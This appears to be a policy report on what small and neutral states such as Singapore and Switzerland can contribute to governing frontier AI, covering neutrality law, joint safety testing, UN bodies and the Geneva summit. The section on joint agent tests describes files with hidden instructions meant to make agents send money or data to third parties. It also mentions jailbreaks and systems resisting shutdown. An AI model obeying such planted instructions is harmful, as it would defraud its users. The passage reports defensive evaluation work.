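# What small and neutral states can contribute to governing advanced AI

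## Small states, neutral states and the governance of advanced AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Governing it means limiting how those companies build and release their models, and checking whether they comply. Nearly all of the companies are American or Chinese, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risks spread much further. The risks it describes are help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that resist correction or shutdown.

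Some 190 governments have a stake in decisions about advanced AI that they do not make. A few of the smaller ones have a good deal of experience in this position. Switzerland, Singapore, Austria, Norway and Finland have each hosted talks between hostile powers, tested samples for a treaty, or campaigned against a weapon they could never have stopped alone. It is unclear how far that experience applies to AI, and the answer probably differs from task to task.

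### Who builds frontier AI, and what it takes

A frontier model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights can run the model.

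The computing power that does this work goes by the name of compute, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Lawmakers have begun to write FLOP counts into statutes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Californian law of 2025, SB 53, reserves the word "frontier" for models above 10²⁶. For a sense of scale, take the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a unit of account. It manages very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a company with 100,000 of them would reach the Californian line in

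10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about a month. A run of that size takes a very large building and a power supply to match, which is why so many proposals for AI rules start from the hardware. Weights are much harder to keep track of, since a thief can copy them like any other file.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. Verification is a check on whether claims are true. Between rival states, the word has a more demanding sense, which comes from arms control. It means checking, using methods the party accepts, that a party keeps an agreed rule.

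Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The Chinese figure is less certain than the American one because the estimate relies on customs records and many chips are smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total compute.

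Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The phrase "two AI superpowers" therefore somewhat overstates China's position in chips and revenue. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, earn together. China still counts as the second power because its companies, unlike those of any third country, build models that come close to the frontier.

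### Small states, neutral states and middle powers

Small states have no official definition. The closest equivalent is the entry rule of the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore founded with Barbados and Cabo Verde in 1992 and has chaired ever since. Shanmugam (2012), then Singapore's foreign minister, gave the rule as a population of ten million or fewer, and added that members that outgrow the limit can stay. The forum now has 108 members (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Small States*), more than half of the UN. Most of them could not run a weapons laboratory or a supercomputer. The few small states that come up in discussions of AI are rich and unrepresentative.

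"Middle power" is an even looser term. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition, and writers on AI mostly use it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues instead define an "AI middle power" by its position, as a state that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, a regional rule-maker or a party to negotiations. Their list of twenty includes India, Kenya, Switzerland and Singapore. France and Canada are borderline because each has a company that trains general-purpose models (Mistral and Cohere), though according to outside estimates neither had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2026.

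Each of the twenty states has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". They have made limited progress through domestic legislation. Only 22% of the relevant provisions the team found are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires a model's developer to have it evaluated. This is a major reason to look at what such states can do abroad.

Neutrality is separate from size. A neutral state stays out of military alliances and other states' wars, by law or settled policy. The five states that come up most often in this field are all small, but they differ greatly on neutrality.

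| State | Population, roughly | Military position |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9 million | Permanently neutral, with international recognition since 1815 |
| Austria | 9 million | Permanently neutral under a constitutional law of 1955; EU member |
| Singapore | 6 million | Non-aligned by policy, with no legal status of neutrality |
| Norway | 5.6 million | Founding member of NATO, 1949 |
| Finland | 5.6 million | Outside alliances until it joined NATO in 2023; EU member |

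Singapore's government rejects the label "neutral", though outsiders often apply it. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan said in August 2024 that the aim was to act consistently on principle and long-term interest, and "not to be neutral", as The Star reports in *‘We do not take sides, we uphold principles’* (2024). The country's first foreign minister, Rajaratnam, held a similar view. He said non-alignment meant freedom to judge each question on its merits, and never meant pretending not to know right from wrong (*Quote by S. Rajaratnam on Non-alignment*).

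Singapore stays out of the Quad and AUKUS, two security groupings that include the United States, and out of BRICS, which includes China and Russia. In *PQ Reply on Major Power Blocs*, Balakrishnan (2024) says this has brought "less pressure on us" because other governments have learned that hectoring Singapore does not work. He was a minister defending his own policy in parliament, which is a reason to discount the claim a little, but the mechanism is plausible.

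### What neutrality means in law, and how it has narrowed

The law of neutrality covers less than the everyday word suggests. Its core text is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), one of the Hague Conventions, which makes a neutral state's territory inviolable. States at war may not move troops or munitions across that territory, or set up a wireless station there to reach their forces, and the neutral state must not let them. A neutral state need not stop arms exports or close its telegraph cables to either side, but any restrictions it imposes must apply to both sides alike. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs adds that a neutral state must stay out of war, maintain its own defence and supply no mercenaries.

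The law of neutrality applies to wars between states, not to civil wars or operations that the UN Security Council has authorised. It has very little bearing on a peacetime rivalry over AI. A neutral state's contribution in such a rivalry comes from its policy and reputation, above all from the fact that no treaty obliges it to fight on either side.

The law of neutrality could become relevant again if two AI powers went to war while one of them was using computers on neutral soil. Lawyers would have to decide whether a data centre is more like a forbidden military wireless station or a telegraph cable, which a neutral state may leave open. The Swiss government's *Switzerland’s policy of neutrality* describes how international law works in digital space as an unresolved question.

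The powers that had defeated Napoleon formally recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815. They did so at Switzerland's request, according to Schindler (1998), and because it suited them to have a Switzerland that nobody dominated, which steadied the balance of power in Europe. By the second half of the nineteenth century, other states were entrusting permanently neutral states with special international tasks.

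In negotiations in April 1955, an Austrian delegation promised the Soviet Union that Austria would become neutral on the Swiss model. The promise opened the way to the treaty under which the four occupying powers withdrew. On 26 October, the first day without foreign troops, parliament passed the *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), which permanently rules out military alliances and foreign bases. Austria then pursued what Tichy, in *Austria's Permanent Neutrality*, calls "active neutrality" by offering itself as a meeting place for East and West, mediating in conflicts, and becoming the third seat of the UN.

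Austria and Switzerland have both narrowed their neutrality since the Cold War. Tichy, a legal adviser to Austria's foreign ministry, describes two changes in Austria's position. During the Kuwait crisis of 1990–91, Austria concluded that its neutrality did not apply to force authorised by the Security Council. When it joined the EU in 1995, it amended its constitution so that it could take full part in the common foreign policy, including sanctions. Austria still keeps the core commitments of 1955, which are to stay out of wars and military alliances and to allow no foreign bases. Switzerland relaxed its practice of neutrality with a government white paper in 1993, and it adopted most of the EU's sanctions in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland and Sweden gave up non-alignment and joined NATO, in April 2023 and March 2024 respectively.

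The sanctions set off a long argument in Switzerland, and opponents gathered enough signatures to force a vote. Their initiative would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. It would have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be, and barred non-UN sanctions on states at war, though measures against sanctions evasion would have stayed lawful. On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of voters rejected it, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that every canton voted no. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said that the vote was not against neutrality and that the government would keep deciding on sanctions case by case.

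Both sides said their approach would support Swiss mediation. The initiative called for Switzerland to use its neutrality to mediate, while the government's summary in the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* says the existing, flexible practice helps the country offer its good offices, or services as a go-between. The vote does not settle which side is right, because doubts about the sponsors' motives also counted against the proposal, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. In any case, the parties' opinion is the one that matters to a mediator. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether Switzerland, having followed the EU on Russia, would one day follow the United States on chips.

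Nicolas Ramseier, who heads the Geneva Centre for Neutrality, argues in Swissinfo's *Global call for active neutrality launched from Geneva* that mistrust between the powers raises demand for neutral zones, "both physical and digital". He concedes, however, that it has become harder to get anyone to accept a neutral position.

### What a third party could do for rivals

An agreement on frontier AI between rival powers would need facts that both sides believe, rules that both accept, a way to check compliance, and a place to do the work. A third party has to offer something the rivals cannot easily get alone, because they could try to supply all of this themselves. The United States and China can talk directly, and under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases without a neutral intermediary.

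Establishing what AI models can do is difficult because a few private companies hold the best information, and a government tends to read its rival's test results as propaganda. Researchers from rival countries may find it easier to compare findings or run the same test together if the invitation comes from a country with no frontier AI company. A state that brings parties together and runs their meeting is called a convener.

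States with no AI models to protect can also propose rules, and they are open to less suspicion than the United States or China, though they have less to offer in exchange. Beijing would see an American plan to cap training runs as an attempt to freeze a seven-to-one lead in compute, while Washington would see a Chinese plan as an attempt to close that lead. States that campaign for general acceptance of a new standard of conduct are called norm entrepreneurs. They can start without the great powers' permission, and they sometimes secure a treaty even when the great powers don't sign it.

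Neutral states look most useful, on paper, as verifiers. An inspector has to see enough to confirm compliance, but the inspected state fears that the inspector might also see chip designs, training methods or model weights. That fear is well founded if the inspector works for a rival. Using a neutral laboratory or team of inspectors reduces the fear but does not remove it, as Switzerland's history shows. For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold rigged cipher machines to governments in more than 120 states on behalf of the American and German intelligence services that controlled it. *Operation RUBICON* (2023), a legal study of the affair, finds that Swiss intelligence knew by 1993 at the latest and let the operation run until 2018. Any state that relies on a neutral state's equipment therefore has good reason to want to inspect it.

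The work also needs a site equipped with AI chips. A compute host would supply a data centre where the parties could run joint tests or inspect a model on machines that neither of them controls. The host's law could protect the building and its staff much as it protects an embassy, but it could not protect the chips in the same way, since they would almost certainly be of American design.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic imperative, and that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI models. Schwab and colleagues also cite a Chatham House study that expects meaningful coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. They are more hopeful themselves. They argue that small and neutral states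 acting alone cannot write treaties that constrain frontier companies, but can build the machinery that a treaty would need.

The dispute cannot be settled from AI alone, because the field is young and has few completed examples of verification. Chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and the law of war have much longer records, but frontier models change every few months, unlike the properties of a nerve agent. Asking the same four questions of each case makes such different fields comparable.

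1. What asset did the state bring? It may be a laboratory, a venue, money, chips or a reputation, and some of these are far easier to replace than others.
2. Whose consent did it need? A campaign needs none to begin, a meeting needs the guests to turn up, and an inspection needs the agreement of the party with something to hide.
3. What did it achieve? A declaration with many signatures counts for less than a change in what a government or a developer actually does.
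4. What stopped it? A shortage of money or skill is something a small, rich state can fix. A great power's refusal usually is not.

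## Singapore: bringing rival researchers together and testing models jointly

Singapore has twice brought researchers from American and Chinese institutions together to agree on what AI safety research should tackle first. Its AI safety institute has also led joint tests in which several governments evaluated the same models. These are among the few attempts by a small state to convene researchers or run tests on general-purpose AI itself, and their results can now be judged.

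### The Singapore Consensus

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration. Davies (2025) reports in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Singapore's government decided not to wait for the next summit, a year away in India, and held the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the conference, told Davies that Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

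More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. The planning committee had eight members, including Yoshua Bengio of the Canadian institute Mila, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from the event, lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese contributors came mostly from universities and state-backed institutes such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and nobody on the list worked for a large Chinese AI company. All the contributors took part as individuals, so Davies's phrase "leaders from 11 countries" makes the event sound more official than it was.

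Before the conference, the committee wrote a consultation draft that drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Participants commented in person and in writing over several rounds, and the editors aimed to keep the points on which researchers broadly agreed. The text sorts technical research into three areas.

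- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes secure facilities in which outsiders could examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it to that specification and check the result.
- **Control** covers how to monitor a system once it is running and intervene when it misbehaves. In this edition it also includes research on preparing society for failures.

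Song and colleagues exclude policy research without giving a reason, but their discussion of "areas of mutual interest" suggests one. Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information, because a crash hurts both. Song and colleagues think some AI research is similar, and their first example is defining risk thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities call for action. Tegmark made the same point more bluntly when he told Davies that the companies could share their worries without sharing their "secret sauce". The same reasoning does not apply to a rule on who may train the largest models. Leaving policy out probably made the agreement possible, but it also meant that the agreement required little of those who agreed to it.

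According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said at a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that the field had moved fast enough to need a second edition. The second exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and its report followed in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area, on the grounds that incidents were growing despite efforts to prevent them. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They include giving an agent the least access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

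The list of contributors changed more than the text did. It included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Two researchers came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which reports to China's industry ministry. The American contributors still came mainly from companies, universities and non-profits.

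Bengio and colleagues repeat that the Consensus is "not a policy document", but they have moved closer to policy in a new note. It groups the research by problem, from cyberattacks to loss of control, and recommends work on hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing secrets, which is the central problem of verification. Although the project covers only methods, the note concedes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better ones will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

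In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding" for the priorities and hoped that they would move the effort from dialogue to action. Neither edition obliges a developer to do anything. Singapore has shown that people from rival companies will edit a document together. By the second year, they included people from the Chinese companies that build the models.

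### Testing the same models in several countries

Singapore's institute belongs to a network that governments founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

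The network held its first two joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third on AI agents, according to UK AISI. The American institute helped lead the first. Singapore led the second and half of the third. The published participant lists for those two tests include no institute from either of the two AI powers, the United States and China.

| | Multilingual test | Agent test (Singapore's half) |
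|---|---|---|
| Subject | Five kinds of harm, including privacy breaches and violent crime | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One larger closed model, one smaller open-weight model |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Size | 699 prompts in the full English set | 156 tasks per language, with 132 simulated tools |
| Average result, by human verdict | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | About 46% and 23% of tasks passed |
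| How often an AI judge disagreed with humans | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants divided the work in the multilingual test. The institutes translated the English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages received only part of the set. Singapore put the prompts to both models using Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A third model then marked each answer as acceptable or not. Speakers of each language at the institutes marked the same answers by hand, and their marks overrode the model's where they differed.

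Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15%. Defences were weakest against jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. The AI judge often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice.

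These figures are rough, since they come from one run per language and often from a single annotator. The more lasting lesson is that a test that works in one country or language can easily mislead in another. One prompt tried to get a model to help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotator who marked the Cantonese answers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so there was no copyright to infringe there. In the Farsi test, the AI judge recognised a refusal only if it came at the start of an answer, but Farsi refusals tend to begin with an explanation. A laboratory that relied on that judge would have underestimated how often the model refused in Farsi.

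Agents made comparison harder still. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks and Britain the work on cybersecurity. In Singapore's half, an agent received a task and simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment system. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send someone's money or data to a third party. Some requests were vague enough that a careful assistant would have questioned them, such as sending a document to a person who shares a name with someone else in the address book.

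An agent could fail by committing the fraud, but also by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use the tools, so the low pass rates are not a measure of danger. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. Translation added more errors. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's code, the tool broke and the agent's score could fall. The institutes also disagreed about what counted as harm. For example, they differed on whether an agent could safely send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues advise settling such cases before marking begins.

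They had already corrected some weaknesses of the earlier test by using two AI judges, keeping the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main worksheet, and having Australia, Japan and South Korea check Singapore's marking of the English results. Even so, a gap of two percentage points between languages meant a difference of about three tasks.

If rival governments reach an agreement on AI, then test the same model and get different answers, each can accuse the other of rigging the test. The evidence above suggests that an innocent mistranslation could be enough to start such a dispute. Laboratories that analyse samples for chemical weapons guard against this problem with regular proficiency tests. AI testers are at a much earlier stage. The network finished its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026. UK AISI summarises it as advice on choosing benchmarks, matching settings and scoring,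 drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping logs.

Who controls the test also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the multilingual exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but they did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Kenya contributed more to the agent test, writing ten fraud tasks and the tools they needed. Japan and Australia were in a stronger position in the multilingual exercise because they reran part of it. A government that cannot rerun a test has to trust whoever ran it, and a great power is unlikely to accept having to rely on Singapore the way Kenya did.

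The multilingual test also did not show whether OpenAI or Alibaba would let a Singaporean team examine an unreleased model. Neither model tested was close to the present frontier, and both were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so Singapore did not need a developer's permission.

Singapore has other ways to reach China. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of its Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists China among the participants in a regional challenge that Singapore organised to probe models for failures in Asian languages and cultures. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. In April 2026 it co-hosted the standards committee's meeting, which American and Chinese delegates attended, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). If the United States and China both adopt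 it, a common standard would do more to make test results comparable than another joint test among allies.

### Does opacity give Singapore influence?

In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics offers a theory of why states in Singapore's position should matter. Tran calls them "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and ties to both powers but cannot impose rules on anyone.

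1. AI models are opaque and will remain so. Their complexity defeats explanation, and companies and governments also have commercial and security reasons to keep them closed.
2. Regulators therefore stop asking how a model reached its answer and rely on procedures such as certification, audits and disclosure. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs on the strength of trials without always knowing why they work.
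3. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. A capable state with a good reputation can certify, mediate and translate between their systems of rules.
4. That work gives the state influence over the rules themselves.

Tran finds three versions of the strategy. South Korea delays its commitments, India reframes the debate around development, and Singapore practises "selective alignment", working with each power on particular tasks without joining either camp.

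The evidence from Singapore supports the first two steps fairly well. The joint tests assessed models entirely by their behaviour, even when the weights were publicly available. Singapore has also built the kind of procedures Tran describes. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit. Harjani (2025) explains that it assesses AI systems against 11 principles, such as fairness and security. In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit private testing firms, which it planned to launch in the third quarter of that year. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes the scheme as the first in Asia.

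The argument has little evidence for its third step. Singapore's accreditation scheme is meant for organisations that use AI in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring. Teo told the May conference that the government wants them to have their systems properly tested, but that they naturally ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" Beijing would instead want to know whether an American company has secretly trained a model above an agreed limit, and accrediting a firm that checks hiring software does not help to answer that.

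Tran gives no example of Washington or Beijing relying on a Singaporean certificate, and there is no publicly known case. The closest is a mapping that Singapore and the American standards institute NIST published in 2023 to show how AI Verify corresponds to NIST's framework. It helps companies follow both, but it does not commit the US government to accepting Singapore's findings. Tran's evidence of Singapore's influence is mostly about its data centres and undersea cables, its seat at summits, and the adoption of its governance framework by industry groups. Tran says the cases are a first exploration, not a full causal theory.

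Tran's reasoning also has a problem. Nobody, including a certifier in Singapore, can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so the model's complexity gives Singapore no advantage over Washington. Neutrality could help with secrecy, since a company might show a neutral tester what it would hide from a rival government, but Tran does not explain why the company would let the tester in. Opacity may create demand for a trusted intermediary without giving anyone a reason to choose Singapore, or even to use an intermediary.

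### Ties to both sides

Singapore's claim to stand between the United States and China became harder to make in December 2025, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres, and to reduce dependence on rivals. China is not a member. Singapore depends on trade, so it had obvious reasons to join, and joining does not make it a military ally of the United States. But a Chinese official could reasonably see it as taking a side on the hardware that matters most to China's AI companies.

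American officials have also had doubts about Singapore. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of the company's revenue, but shipments there accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, but the gap drew attention to the possibility that restricted chips were reaching China through Singaporean companies. In February 2025 Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final destination of servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

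Commerce explains much of the rest of Singapore's position. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) notes that the country hosts both American and Chinese technology firms and is nicknamed "Digital Switzerland". *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about US$234 million) to the local AI industry and that Tencent has expanded its investment there. The companies come for customers, engineers and predictable laws. Teo is open about Singapore's own commercial motive, calling safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". This motive need not make Singapore a worse host, because earning money from both sides gives it a strong reason to offend neither. But it also gives Singapore a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass a large investor.

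Ang also describes how little protection a company gets from being based in Singapore when a great power objects. Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta that December for $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale because Manus still had operations in China. In June the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model. Singapore had no veto over either decision.

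Even so, the meetings continued. The Chinese delegates to the standards committee came to Singapore four months after it joined Pax Silica, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the second Consensus the month after Beijing's ruling on Manus. Trust in Singapore as a host has survived so far and, judging by who attends, may have grown.

Inspection would require much more trust than a conference. Researchers at a two-day conference choose what to reveal, but an inspector verifying limits on AI training would probably have to count the chips in Chinese data centres. China has so many smuggled chips that a Singaporean inspector would be likely to find some. That inspector would work for a government that prosecutes people over such shipments and belongs to a supply-chain group led by the United States, which restricted the chips. China would therefore have good reason to ask for an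 inspector from another country.

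## The UN dialogue, the Geneva summit and the US-China talks

The researchers who met in Singapore spoke only for themselves, so people from OpenAI and Huawei could edit the same document. Officials have less freedom, but they can make commitments for their governments. Small states have tried to bring officials together on AI by drafting United Nations resolutions and hosting summits. In 2026 the United States and China also began talks in each other's cities, without a third country as host.

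### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the members of the UN promised in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion of how to govern it. Negotiating the details took almost another year. The president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, to run the negotiations. They drafted a resolution and revised it in response to objections until no country insisted on a vote. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025.

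A small state that writes the drafts gains some influence because it chooses the starting point and proposes the compromises, but it cannot overrule anyone. Under the resolution, no country may have more than two of the 40 seats on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so the United States and China can hold no more than any other country. In return, governments limited the panel to summarising research once a year, without prescribing policy or covering military uses of AI.

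The UN chose the panel's members through an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not block the appointments. However, the panel cannot make an American company hand over test results it wants to keep private.

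The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. El Salvador and Estonia, both small states, co-chaired the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The formal product of each Dialogue is a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, and governments did not negotiate a joint text in Geneva. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

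The UN mostly offers countries a chance to take part. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, cites a 2024 UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. The Dialogue gives all of them a seat, but they have no frontier companies to restrain, so an agreement among themselves changes little until the United States or China joins.

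### The Geneva AI Summit

Switzerland's main effort as a convener is the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, the fifth in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. In *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers since released, the Swiss departments responsible for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA) gave five aims for hosting it. One is to build bridges between the powers. The others include showing off Swiss AI research, encouraging Swiss firms to use AI, and protecting Geneva's position, because the departments feared that UN headquarters would pull digital policy to New York and that cities in the Gulf and elsewhere in Europe would lure international organisations away.

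The summit series has no formal procedure for choosing hosts, but by custom the current host has a large say in who comes next. Other countries also wanted the 2027 summit, and Swiss officials courted India, the 2026 host, from December 2024 onwards. They co-chaired one of the summit's working groups and planned a joint event at Davos and a stand at the New Delhi exhibition. Ambassador Thomas Schneider accepted the role of host for Switzerland in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, in a statement published as *From New Delhi to Geneva*.

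The Geneva summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are using AI for prosperity and making that use safe and trustworthy, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss federal communications office. The office says it deliberately kept the framework open because the field moves fast. That is sensible, but it meant that less than a year before the summit, governments had no specific proposal to prepare for.

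In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Her tasks are to shape its direction, bring in senior people and push for concrete initiatives. From 2016 to 2025 she ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN is good preparation for this work, since physicists from hostile countries worked together there throughout the Cold War. It also shows the limits of such institutions, because its member states ended cooperation with Russia in 2024, while Gianotti was in charge.

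The Swiss departments UVEK and EDA first estimated that the Geneva summit would cost about 5 million Swiss francs, compared with roughly 43 million for Britain's summit and 11 million for France's. By August 2026 the estimate had reached nearly 6 million, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Two choices explain most of the saving. The departments planned for ministers rather than heads of government, whose attendance would have added several million francs, mainly for security. They also wanted to hold the summit right before or after AI for Good, a large annual conference that the UN's telecommunications agency already runs in Geneva.

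The draft budget of December 2025 suggests how the organisers saw the work. It sets aside 85,000 francs for about five working groups, enough for online sessions and one in-person meeting per group. It also includes 130,000 francs for winning the event, 375,000 for lunches and coffee breaks, and 575,000 for communication. The budget lists no salaries for the officials who will draft any texts, so it understates the effort spent on substance. Still, one in-person meeting per group is little preparation for an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

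Sponsors pay part of the summit's costs. The draft terms offered those who paid at least 250,000 francs a speaker on a panel in the official programme and two places at a VIP dinner. The government has since ruled that sponsors may not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. It has to enforce that rule if it wants rival powers to trust the agenda, particularly if any of the sponsors sells AI.

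#### What the Swiss want from it

*Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy*, published in April 2026 by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva and the organisers of the AI conference GenAI Zürich, reports what people thought the summit should do. It draws on an invitation-only round table, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate, and on 52 substantive written submissions. Respondents were tired of summits that only issue principles. They asked for things people could use afterwards, such as audit templates, training programmes and pilot projects.

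Respondents most often raised two groups of topics. The first was open and trustworthy infrastructure that would make countries less dependent on a few large providers. The second was security, humanitarian law and human rights, including the military use of AI. Loss of control over frontier models was not among the leading themes, and some participants wanted less discussion of risk in general. The respondents chose to take part, so their answers are a guide to the interests of the Swiss AI community but offer little evidence of what the US or Chinese government would accept.

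Respondents were more divided on neutrality than the usual Swiss rhetoric suggests. Many called it a core strength. Others preferred to talk about the credibility that institutions earn over time, citing the financial regulator FINMA as an example. The second view fits the evidence from Singapore, which rejects the label "neutral" and still attracts both sides.

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, describes in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) how members of every parliamentary group submitted the same motion. It called on the government to aim higher for the Geneva summit and to provide the money. After some hesitation, the government recommended that parliament accept it. A Swiss motion binds the government only once both chambers have passed it, and recommending one commits the government to little. Even so, support from every group, including those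 that disagree about neutrality, makes it harder for the government to settle for a summit that is little more than a trade fair.

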